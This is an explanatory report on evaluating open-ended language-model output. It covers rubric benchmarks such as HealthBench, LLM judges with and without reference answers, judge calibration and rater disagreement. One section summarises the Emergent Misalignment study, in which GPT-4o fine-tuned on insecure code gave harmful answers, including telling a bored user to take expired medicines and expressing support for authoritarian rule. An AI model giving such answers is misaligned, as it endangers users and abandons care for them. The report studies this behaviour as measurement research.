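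Which score is better depends on the use. Someone who plans to edit a draft may care most about how much of it is right, while someone filing a legal document can't use one that lacks a required section.

### HealthBench's judge, scores and successors

OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to decide which HealthBench criteria a response meets. It found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. But agreement among clinicians can itself be low. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) reports that on MedHELM, another medical benchmark, clinicians' agreement with each other was only 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and a panel of judges' agreement with clinicians was 0.47.

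In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench scores for seven of its models, ranging from 32.0 for GPT-4o to 59.8 for o3. On HealthBench Hard, a more difficult subset, scores ranged from 0 to 31.6. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses only 34 important criteria that at least two physicians validated, the same models scored between 82.6 and 92.8. Most of the models already did what several physicians agreed was essential. The much larger differences on the full benchmark seem to come mainly from criteria specific to individual conversations.

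HealthBench no longer separates the best models well. In November 2026, *InclusionMed* reported a test of eight models on it and left it out of a new medical index for that reason, but kept the 525-case HealthBench Professional. When HealthBench Professional came out, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on it, or 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, while physicians' responses scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Scoring by criteria makes it easier to see where models are weak. The ten highest-ranked models in the index all did better on patient communication than on clinical decisions.

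HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. When most of a rubric's criteria add points, a longer response has more chances to earn them. It loses points for its length only if the rubric includes a criterion against padding or excessive detail.

HealthBench scores are comparable only if the same judge awarded them. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small model on health questions and had three judges grade the same saved responses to 500 prompts using the physicians' criteria. The model scored 73.9% with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 67.5% with GPT-5 mini and 57.1% with Claude Sonnet 5. Differences in the judges' strictness therefore shifted its score by up to 16.8 points, but all three scored it higher than a second model, by 2.7 to 3.5 points.

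### How benchmark makers write rubrics now

Asking physicians to write 48,000 criteria is expensive, so newer benchmarks often have a model write the first draft. *XpertBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind a set of 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and education:

1. An expert writes a task based on real work and supplies a reference answer.
2. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric from the task and the reference answer.
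3. The same expert or another one rewrites the criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 10.
4. At least one more expert in the field reviews every criterion, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks.

Most tasks have 15 to 40 criteria. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also given GPT-5's response to the same task, along with an expert's verdict and reasons for each criterion, to show how strictly to apply them. Its preferences agreed with the experts' 52 percentage points more often than they disagreed, which would mean 76% agreement and 24% disagreement if there were no ties. On a subset of 245 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 66.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last of 14 models with 38.2%, even though it was the judge and had helped to draft rubrics, so any bias towards itself wasn't large enough to lift it out of last place.

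Experts wrote the 4,014 criteria in *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 203 tasks for AI agents that search the web and write reports. The work took more than 4,500 hours, or over an hour per criterion. About 40% of the criteria name a specific number, event or document, so the judge can check them without searching the web.

The instructions for open-ended tasks, such as recommendations, tell the experts to allow for valid alternatives. In an example with two fictional subscription plans, one criterion requires the response to recommend either plan, while another requires it to state what Plan A costs. A criterion that depends on a particular example has to be optional unless the user asked for that example.

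The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.4%, and only one other scored above 50%. Some runs failed because the agent asked the user a question, the test had no user to answer it, and the agent never produced a report to grade. Asking may still be the best response to an underspecified prompt.

Other rubrics are written without a reference answer. For OfficeTown, a model drafts the criteria from the task and its source documents, a separate model-based review checks for restrictions that the task doesn't justify, and 71 experts suggested changes. Zhang and colleagues built a fixed library of more than 100 criteria for health advice, from which a model selects the relevant ones for each question. Automatic verdicts based on this library agreed much better with a panel of six experts (kappa 0.79) than verdicts based on general principles did (0.43). A fixed library takes little work to apply to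 new questions, but it can miss details that matter only to one question.

### Criteria that only rule answers out

People often agree more easily on what makes an answer bad than on what makes it good. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user, then asked the model questions unrelated to code.

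The eight main questions included what the model would do as ruler of the world, what it would wish for and what a bored user could do. None of them has an expected answer, but some responses are clearly bad, such as one that told a bored user to look for expired medicines to take.

A judge, also GPT-4o but without the extra training, gave each response two scores from 0 to 100. The alignment score was low if the response showed, for example, an intention to harm people or support for authoritarian rule. The coherence score measured whether the response made sense. The researchers discarded responses with a coherence score below 50 and counted the rest as misaligned if their alignment score was below 30. The coherence threshold matters because training can damage a model and make it write gibberish, which isn't evidence of bad intentions.

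The trained model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers had picked these questions partly because they gave a model the opportunity to misbehave. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%. The exact percentages depend on the thresholds, but the choice of thresholds is less likely to explain the difference between the two models.

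This method measures how often a model gives clearly bad answers, but it doesn't distinguish between good and mediocre ones. A response with an alignment score of 45 counts the same as one with a score of 95. A model that answered every question with a bland, harmless sentence would get a perfect result.

The same problem can arise within an ordinary rubric, depending on how a criterion is worded. The model that Tkachenko and colleagues used to draft criteria for the peanut question wrote several that began with "does not", such as not reassuring the user that the friend can safely stay at home. If such a criterion carries positive points, a blank response earns them. HealthBench's negative points avoid this, because a blank response scores zero on those criteria.

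The researchers' program removed criteria that an evasive or weak response could satisfy. On the peanut question, this raised the correlation between the model-written rubric's ranking of eight responses and the physicians' from 0.42 to 0.93. That gain was unusually large, since across four benchmarks the first round of pruning raised the average correlation only from 0.395 to 0.408.

A rubric with only negative criteria needs a different formula, since HealthBench's would divide by zero. Rao and Callison-Burch start at 100% and subtract the share of penalty points that the response incurs. If the possible penalties are 6, 3 and 1 points, a response that incurs only the 3-point penalty scores 1 − 3/10, or 70%.

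### Does the single expected answer come back?

A rubric may still depend on an expected answer if its author wrote it by turning each part of one good response into a criterion. Suppose the reference answer about the colleague recommends a private conversation. The criteria might then require the response to suggest a private conversation, recommend having it soon and offer an opening sentence. Advice to keep records for a few months would fail all three, however good it is. Such a rubric measures similarity to the reference answer, as BLEU and ROUGE do, but it compares ideas instead of words.

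Tkachenko and colleagues ran into this problem when they had a model compare responses with an expert's answer, list the flaws it found and turn them into new criteria. The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices, which risked penalising valid alternatives, so the researchers left this step out of their method.

XpertBench also starts from a reference answer, and its experts can remove criteria that are too narrow. It avoids part of the problem by including only tasks with clearly definable success criteria and excluding those that depend on subjective preference. This makes the rubrics more reliable, but the benchmark doesn't show how well the method would work for more subjective tasks, such as writing a wedding toast.

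Jing discusses a benchmark that takes its criteria from experts' survey articles. The benchmark tests whether a model finds certain facts and draws certain inferences, but not whether it can ask a better question than the experts did. Jing doesn't regard this as a fault, as long as nobody treats a high score as proof of anything the criteria don't cover.

The objection therefore applies to some rubrics but not all. "Recommends one of the two plans and explains why" doesn't favour either plan, and "recommends a concrete next step" doesn't favour talking over keeping records. A benchmark maker can test a rubric by writing two good responses that differ in content and scoring both. If one loses points just because it took a different approach, the criterion responsible is too narrow. This test covers only the approaches that somebody thinks of, so it helps to have someone who hasn't seen the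 first response write the second.

Even a rubric that passes this test reflects somebody's view of what matters. A rubric for a Gothic horror story could give most of its points to a sense of dread or to psychological ambiguity. Both choices are reasonable, but they could lead to opposite rankings of the same two stories.

### Do different rubrics give the same scores?

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) tested how much the choice of criteria affects scores. They had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 judge responses to 100 writing tasks. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between two judges' scores was about 0.24. When all three used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria under them, the correlation rose to about 0.62. Giving them an identical rubric made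 little further difference.

The researchers slightly overstate their result when they conclude that most of the agreement between judges comes from the shared structure and not from a shared understanding of quality. Two people who both measure a table's length will agree more than if one measures its length and the other its weight, but their agreement is still real. The experiment also covered responses from only two models, and the correlations were calculated within each model. Responses from the same model probably differ less in quality than responses from different models, which tends to lower the correlations. The experiment had no human ratings, so it can't show which rubrics were better.

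The result still shows that agreement between judges is weak evidence that a rubric is good. Judges who answer the same five questions may agree on the answers even if the questions are the wrong ones.

Other studies measure different kinds of agreement, which are easy to mix up:

| Who or what agreed | Criteria | Agreement | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | The same, by experts | 78.5% (kappa 0.53) | Rao and Callison-Burch |
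| A judge and experts | The same, by experts | kappa 0.58 | Tkachenko and colleagues |
| Non-experts and experts | The same, by experts | 64.0% (kappa 0.28) | Tkachenko and colleagues |
| Experts with each other | The same, by experts | kappa 0.72 | Wang and colleagues |
| Rankings by two rubrics, one judge | One by a model, one by experts | rank correlation 0.43 | Tkachenko and colleagues |

The first four rows show whether different graders reach the same verdict on a criterion. The rows come from different tasks, so small differences between them mean little. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash applied 931 criteria to reports by three research agents. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. Gemini was also more lenient, giving OpenAI's agent 77.1% while Claude gave it 62.0%,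 but both ranked the three agents in the same order.

For the third row, the researchers compared non-experts' verdicts with experts' on 367 criteria. On the same criteria, GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts more closely than the non-experts did (kappa 0.46). Applying even a clear criterion can require specialist knowledge, so replacing the judge with non-experts wouldn't necessarily improve the scores.

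A judge can also repeat the same mistake. When Wang and colleagues tested judges for LifeSearch, Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning gave the same verdict in all three runs on 99% of the criteria, but its verdicts matched the experts' only 76% of the time. The judge they chose, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the experts' verdicts 84% of the time.

The last row compares model-written rubrics with expert-written ones. GPT-5.1 wrote a rubric for each task, and the researchers ranked responses from eight other models once with that rubric and once with the experts'. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.43 across four benchmarks and 0.39 on HealthBench, and this was the best of the six methods they tried. Part of the disagreement must be noise, because each task had only eight responses, several of them from similarly strong models. But a model-written rubric is not yet a substitute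 for an expert's on a single prompt.

Differences in scores on single prompts matter less when a benchmark averages over many prompts. Song and colleagues' three judges shared one checklist and ranked 32 models almost identically (0.99), although their scores for individual responses correlated at only 0.72. On LifeSearch, people who ranked whole reports without the rubric put 19 of 21 pairs of agents in the same order as the rubric scores. This is good evidence for the rubric's overall ranking, at least for agents that differ as much as those seven.

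### Visible choices

Every method of scoring open-ended responses involves choices about what matters, and the best defense of rubrics is that they make those choices visible. A judge that only picks the better of two responses may give reasons, but nobody can be sure that those reasons produced the verdict. With a rubric, a critic can point to a criterion and argue that it should be removed.

The critic can also calculate the effect of a change. If a physician thought that offering a drink to someone with a swollen throat deserved −10 points instead of −6, the score in the earlier example would fall from 27% to 0%. If the benchmark's makers saved the judge's verdicts, they could recalculate every score without running the judge again and see whether the models' ranking changed. They could also find the criteria on which graders disagree most and reword them.

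Readers can check the criteria in a rubric more easily than they can notice missing ones. One of Song and colleagues' tasks was to write an investors' presentation for an education company in China after 2021. A model proposed rapid growth through after-school tutoring, although China had banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects in 2021. With the standard checklist, all three judges gave the presentation more than 9 out of 10, praising features such as its professional format. When the researchers told the judges to recall relevant facts before writing their own criteria, GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7 and Claude gave it 6.5, but Gemini still gave it 9.9. Only a reader who knew about the ban would have noticed that the original checklist did not cover it.

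## Judging factual correctness with and without a reference answer

An open-ended response can still contain statements that are true or false. A good essay explaining annuities could start with their history, a worked example or a warning about fees. But an annuity is a contract that pays a regular income, usually in return for money paid to an insurer beforehand, so an essay that defines it as a kind of savings account is wrong and falls outside the acceptable set for this prompt.

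To grade an essay about annuities, a judge has to know what an annuity is or be able to find out. If the judge has the same misconception as the essay, it will probably accept the mistake.

### Four conditions for a judge

| Reference | What the judge checks the response against | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | What it already knows | It accepts errors that it doesn't recognise |
| The judge's own answer | An answer it writes before grading | It rejects correct responses when its own answer is wrong |
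| Another model's answer | A stored answer that nobody may have checked | The stored answer contains errors |
| An expert's answer | An answer that a specialist wrote or checked | It is expensive, and the judge may treat it as the only good answer |

In all but the first condition, the reference helps the judge find mistakes, whereas a baseline model's output is only there for comparison.

MT-Bench gives its judge model-written references for mathematics, reasoning and coding, which improved the judge's agreement with people. Many of the references later turned out to be wrong. To measure the effect of such errors, a group of researchers corrected the mathematics and reasoning references by hand and built a new benchmark, BFF-Bench, with 160 questions about business and finance. Analysts at a financial services company wrote the new references and checked them until no reviewer found an error.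 People then labelled 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect.

Five models took the test and also served as judges. For each judge, the table separates the questions it had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. It shows the agreement (Cohen's kappa) between the judge and the human labels on which of two responses was more correct.

| Judge | Judge was right: no reference | Own answer | Expert's | Judge was wrong: no reference | Own answer | Expert's |
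|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it couldn't answer. Writing its own answer first helped each judge only on the questions it could answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) similarly reports that a judge got better at spotting errors when its own answer was right, but penalised correct responses when it was confident in a wrong answer.

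A judge that can answer 90% of a benchmark's questions may agree well with people overall but still be unreliable on the hardest 10%, where the best models are most likely to differ.

Good references can matter more than a strong judge. When the judges graded one response at a time, Yi 1.5 34B had an F1 score of 0.83 with expert references, while GPT-4o had 0.77 with its own answers as references. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that, when given the reference, models could grade answers to questions they had themselves answered wrongly.

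#### Does an expert have to write the reference?

The figures for expert references are probably somewhat too high. The people who labelled the responses saw the same references and were told to treat them as correct, so a judge that follows a reference will agree with the labellers even where the reference is wrong.

Another of the researchers' tests suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When they gave the judges GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed to be correct, the gap between model-written and expert-written references shrank. The correctness of the reference seems to matter most, so experts can save time by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own. It is better to use a reference from a model other than the judge, because judges were more likely to accept their own wrong responses when they used their own answers as references.

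Checking the reference answers is essential, though. When the references contained deliberate mistakes, the judges rejected many correct responses. Answers to unrelated questions did not have this effect when used as references, so a nearly correct reference can do more harm than an obviously irrelevant one.

### Judges without a reference accept too much

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026), judges working in three languages tended to accept incorrect answers when they had no reference answer. Giving them a reference answer reversed as many as 85% of their verdicts in some settings, though changes this large were not typical. A comparison with human labels for some of the answers showed that the changes were generally improvements.

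Judges are similarly lenient about feedback on computer programs. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, by AICET, a group at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students and then judged each other's feedback. They recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect.

A judge that accepts most incorrect responses gives good and bad models similar scores. Suppose it accepts 96% of correct responses and 75% of incorrect ones. If model A is right 70% of the time, the judge will accept 0.96 × 70% + 0.75 × 30%, or about 90%, of its responses. If model B is right 50% of the time, the judge will accept about 86%. Both scores are far too high, and the 20-point gap between the models shrinks to about four points.

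Without a reference, judges that rate responses on a scale also often give the same response different scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. Even for the most consistent judges, at least one rating in five differed from the score that the judge gave that response most often. For the least consistent, more than half did. The judges chose their words partly at random, so always taking the most probable score would remove most of this variation, but it would not make the score more accurate.

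The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. Some judges gave even the responses that had lost an earlier comparison an average of between 7 and 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the response that GPT-4 preferred a higher score than the other response in 50.1% of pairs and an equal or higher score in 92.6%, so the two responses tied in 42.5% of pairs.

Girrbach and colleagues reduce these ties by using the probability that the judge assigns to each possible score:

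rating = sum of (score × probability of that score)

If the judge gives 7 a probability of 10%, 8 a probability of 60% and 9 a probability of 30%, the probability-weighted average rating is 0.7 + 4.8 + 2.7 = 8.2. Another response might get 8.4, although the judge's most likely score for both is 8. Using these weighted ratings raised average accuracy in choosing the better of two responses by up to five percentage points. Weighting doesn't correct the judge's factual errors, so a judge that consistently classifies an annuity as a savings account will still give a wrong rating, even if that rating is precise and repeatable.

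### When the reference contradicts the judge

A reference helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do so by replacing correct references with false ones. If the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, for example, the false reference might name another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or someone unconnected with football. The judge's task was to grade by the given reference, so it should have accepted the substitute's name and rejected Buffon's.

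The researchers tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions on which the effect was especially large. The original scores differ slightly because the two tests used different selections of questions.

| Judge | Random substitute: original reference | False reference | Plausible substitute: original reference | False reference |
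|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

Half of the answers matched the false reference, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the reference. Llama scored 36.2%, so it must also have accepted some answers that contradicted the reference.

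The judges seem to have understood the task, since a judge's accuracy hardly changed when the false reference matched its own wrong answer. When the false references were random substitutes, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell by 48.7 points. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced that drop to 34.1 points, while asking the model to reason step by step increased it to 66.2.

Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of judges, which seems too strong given their own results. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets, and the version of Qwen3 trained to reason did much better than the ordinary one. Models that reason were reliably better, which wasn't true of larger models.

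It isn't obvious that a judge should follow a false reference. In the BFF-Bench study, GPT-4o once received a reference that confused annuities with individual retirement accounts, a type of American savings account. It pointed out the mistake and accepted the correct response. Lee and colleagues argue that a judge's job in this kind of test is to apply the reference, regardless of what it learned in training. Otherwise nobody can tell which standard it used for a given verdict. Benchmark makers can avoid the dilemma by having the judge follow the reference but flag any conflict for a person to resolve.

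The judge's knowledge is sometimes out of date. A judge trained before May 2025, when Leo XIV became the first pope from the United States, might reject the statement that the pope is American, even if it matches the reference. Judges in the study accepted a new reference most often for facts that change quickly and least often for facts that had long been stable.

### When the reference is only one good answer

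A judge can also follow a reference too closely. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a judge look for factual errors in 632 sentences from summaries of news articles. About half of the sentences contained an error. They also gave the judge the article, a correct summary written by a person, both or neither. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flagged and the share of correct sentences that it did not flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

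| Material shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Human-written summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and human-written summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The human-written summary didn't help on its own, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit, probably because two good summaries include different details. If the article reports that a fire injured three people and the human summary leaves this out, a judge that relies on the human summary will assume that a summary mentioning the injuries made them up. The experiment used one judge and one collection of articles, although two repeat runs gave almost the same results.

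On questions with one right answer, by contrast, references made the judge more accurate. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it saw only the question and the answer, 0.852 when it also saw background information, and 0.919 when it saw the reference instead of the background information. Some of that advantage is automatic, because a correct answer to such a question repeats the reference.

Even with a reference answer, judges can be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts with human verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, using official answers as references. The verdicts agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the judge wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. The judge marked 62.1% of the answers correct, while people marked 72.0% correct. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the official answer but less specific.

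References can be useful for judging open-ended tasks. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing benchmark in which the judge, GPT-5.2, has a professional text as a reference. When the task was to write a complete text, the judge agreed with ratings by 36 experts on which response was better in 92% of pairs. Without the reference, agreement fell to 56%, barely better than chance. The reference made less difference when the task was to fill a gap in an existing text, where agreement fell from 88% to 72% without it.

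The two results are compatible because the references served different purposes. The judge in the news test had to decide whether each sentence was true, and a summary is poor evidence about what it omits. In the writing test, the judge had to decide which text was better, and a professional example can show what good work looks like. The researchers had also based the instructions on the professional texts, so the reference may have contained information about the assignment that the instructions lacked.

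### Checking single claims

When a response can include many different facts, a judge can check each one against a source instead of comparing the whole response with another. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey onto their home. The model had three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information. A judge that had only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also had the passages, it found that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

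Kumar and colleagues also tested three judges on 1,100 single claims, each with a human label for whether a source document supported it. Balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but did worse without the document than the cheapest did with it. The benefit was much smaller for summaries of long documents (0.689 to 0.700), perhaps because the judges had trouble finding the relevant passage.

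A check of this kind has four steps:

1. A model splits the response into claims that can each be true or false. "Annuities are popular and pay a regular income" becomes two claims.
2. A search program finds the passages most relevant to each claim.
3. The judge decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or don't settle it, and cites the sentence it relied on.
4. A program counts the claims in each group.

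The judge often needs only a small part of the source. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, the most relevant 11% of the text let the judge find 98% as many errors as the full text did. But the text has to be relevant. The judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer when given a document about something else, 12.4 when given no document, and 7.5 when given the right one.

Scoring a response only by its share of supported claims can favor cautious answers over thorough ones. A response that makes one safe claim gets 100%, while a thorough one with 19 supported claims and one mistake gets 95%. A benchmark therefore also needs a list of facts that a good response must include, which a rubric can provide. Claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts may still be true, so they should be counted separately from contradicted claims.

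### What a dataset needs

| Example prompt | What to give the judge |
|---|---|
| How does an annuity differ from an individual retirement account? | A reference that an expert has checked |
| Summarise this article. | The article, for checking single claims |
| Write a report on the cost of extending a house. | Reliable sources for the claims, and a list of essential facts |
| Write a metaphor about time. | No factual reference |

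Expert time is most useful on questions that the judge can't answer. To find them, the benchmark's developers can have the judge and several other models answer every prompt, then send an expert the prompts on which the models disagree. Models sometimes share a mistake, so the expert should also check a random sample of the prompts on which the models agree.

For a prompt like the first one, a list of key facts is often a better reference than an essay, because the judge is less likely to penalise an answer for using a different structure or example. The instructions should also state whether a correct but less specific answer counts, since that was one source of disagreement on the legal questions.

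Some responses can't easily be reduced to a list. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, gives three judges from different developers the full reference solution and takes the median of their scores. It also has them grade three control answers for each case: the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case and a text that only repeats the facts of the case. The reference solution should score near the top and the other two near the bottom. If the solution to a different case scores well, the judge is probably rewarding legal style.

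#### Calibrating a judge before removing the reference

References for every prompt may cost too much, and a company that monitors real conversations won't have any. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend testing the judge on a sample with references before relying on it without them. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Draw a sample of responses from every model in the test, and add more incorrect ones if there are few.
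2. Have experts write or check a reference for each prompt and label each response as correct or incorrect. (Responses on which experts reasonably disagree need different treatment.)
3. Run the judge on the sample twice, once with the references and once without.
4. For each run, calculate the share of correct responses that the judge accepted and, separately, the share of incorrect ones.

The two shares make it possible to correct the judge's score on the remaining responses:

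true share correct = (share accepted − a) / (b − a)

where a is the share of incorrect responses that the judge accepts and b is the share of correct ones. In the earlier example, a is 0.75, b is 0.96 and the judge accepted 89.7% of model A's responses, so the estimate is (0.897 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 70%, which is right.

The correction works poorly when a and b are close together. Dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the accepted share by almost five. With 50 incorrect responses in the sample, the estimate of a would also have a standard error of about six percentage points, more than the four-point difference between the scores of models A and B. The judge that had references for the legal questions accepted 3% of incorrect answers and 85% of correct ones, so the correction would increase an error in its accepted share by only about a fifth. If a judge without references distinguishes correct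 from incorrect responses little better than the one in the example, paying for references makes more sense than correcting its scores.

The shares can differ between models, especially if the judge favours its own responses, so estimating them separately for each model is safer. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that a regression fitted to a small set of human labels corrected this kind of bias better than combining the verdicts of several judges.

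Agreement between judges can't replace labels, though it is easier to measure. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, found that small open models agreed with commercial judges more than 80% of the time on tests without reference answers. That is useful for a company that wants to keep its data private, but two judges that make the same factual error will agree on the wrong verdict. Repeatable verdicts can't replace labels either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small judges whose highly repeatable scores correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

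A calibration also goes out of date. If a new model fails only on difficult questions, its mistakes will be harder for the judge to spot than those in the original sample. The judge will accept a larger share of them, and the corrected score will be too high until experts label some of the new model's responses.

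## When raters disagree and more than one verdict is right

Evaluators check a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. This works when an expert can establish which label is right, as with a question about annuities. But judges also grade qualities such as helpfulness and toxicity, where two careful people can reach different verdicts on the same reply without either being wrong. In such cases the grade, like the answer to an open-ended prompt, has no single right value.

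To check an LLM judge, evaluators usually take the raters' majority vote as the gold label and count how often the judge matches it. This ignores the possibility that an item has more than one correct rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what goes wrong when many items are like this. For example, raters may reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is helpful, and the toxicity of a remark can depend on the culture in which someone makes it.

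### Three reasons for a split vote

Suppose a user describes a business idea and a model replies, "Well, that's one way to lose your savings." One hundred people judge whether the reply is toxic, and 60 say yes.

Some of the 40 who said no may have made an error, perhaps by skimming the reply and missing the sarcasm. They would change their answer if they read it again. Others may read the instructions differently, and rereading the reply won't change their answers. The reply isn't toxic if "toxic" means abusive, but it may be if the word means likely to drive someone out of a conversation. A third group may think both answers are reasonable, but the form accepts only one, so they pick one more or less at random.

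A vote of 60 to 40 looks the same whichever of these explanations is true. Guerdan and colleagues try to separate them.

### Forced choices and response sets

A forced choice makes the rater select one option, while a response set contains every option the rater considers reasonable. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, or both.

The table shows two groups of 100 raters who have all read the reply carefully.

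| Options the rater finds reasonable | Divided group | Undecided group |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" | 60 | 20 |
| Only "not toxic" | 40 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 80 |
| **Forced-choice votes, toxic to not toxic** | **60 to 40** | **60 to 40** |

In the undecided group, the 80 people who accept both answers split evenly when they have to choose, which adds 40 votes to each side. The two groups therefore produce the same vote totals, even though 40 people in the divided group reject the label "toxic" and nobody in the undecided group does.

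Guerdan and colleagues write the relationship between opinions and votes as a product:

O = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of raters who hold each response set after careful thought. E is a table of error rates that gives the chance that someone with one response set reports another. F gives the chance that someone who reports a response set picks each option when only one is allowed. The result, O, is the share of votes for each option. For the undecided group, with no errors, the share of votes for "toxic" is 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

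In the model, E and F are the same for all raters of an item. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since real raters differ in how careful they are.

Errors can produce the same vote. If all 100 people in a group would accept only "toxic" when they read the reply properly, but 40 of them misread it, the vote is again 60 to 40. Asking for response sets wouldn't expose the errors, since 60 people would report only "toxic" and 40 only "not toxic", just as in the divided group. To tell carelessness from a real difference of opinion, evaluators have to ask the same people again or let them discuss the item.

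#### What the votes can't reveal

Even if raters make no mistakes, an evaluator generally can't infer their response sets from their votes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the rating task is fully specified, meaning that it has a separate option for every response set a rater might hold. A yes-or-no question becomes fully specified if it also offers "maybe" and tells raters to choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable.

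Adding a "tie" option to pairwise comparisons doesn't let raters report every judgment they might hold. With the options "win", "tie" and "lose", a rater's response set, meaning the options they consider acceptable, could be any of seven combinations. A rater who thinks a response is either slightly better or about as good accepts both "win" and "tie" but can choose only one.

Most existing datasets contain only forced choices. Evaluators can still estimate the response sets if they know how people who cast each vote would have answered the fuller question. In the undecided group, two thirds of the "toxic" voters and all the "not toxic" voters accepted both options. Applying those shares to the votes gives the correct total of 60 × 2/3 + 40 = 80 people who accept both. Evaluators could learn such shares by collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample, but they would have to assume that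 the shares hold for other items. The undecided group's shares would give a completely wrong answer for the divided group, which cast the same votes.

### How validation can pick the wrong judge

Suppose two judges grade the sarcastic reply for the undecided group. Judge X accepts both verdicts, but always outputs "not toxic" when it has to pick one. Judge Y accepts only "toxic". The gold label is "toxic", so Y gets credit and X doesn't. But 80 of the 100 raters have the same response set as X, and 20 have the same one as Y.

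Whether this matters depends on how people use the verdicts. Suppose a company blocks any reply that at least 70% of people think could reasonably be called toxic. With forced-choice votes, the figure is 60% for both groups, so the company allows the reply. With response sets, it is 60% for the divided group but 100% for the undecided one, so the company should block the reply if its users resemble the undecided group. Guerdan and colleagues measure how often a judge's verdicts lead to the same decision to allow or block as the human raters' verdicts. They also measure how much the judge over- or underestimates the share of a model's outputs with some property. If people would classify 20% of a model's replies as toxic and the judge 12%, the judge's error is −8 percentage points.

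A win rate is also a share of this kind, so forced choices can distort leaderboards as well as content filters.

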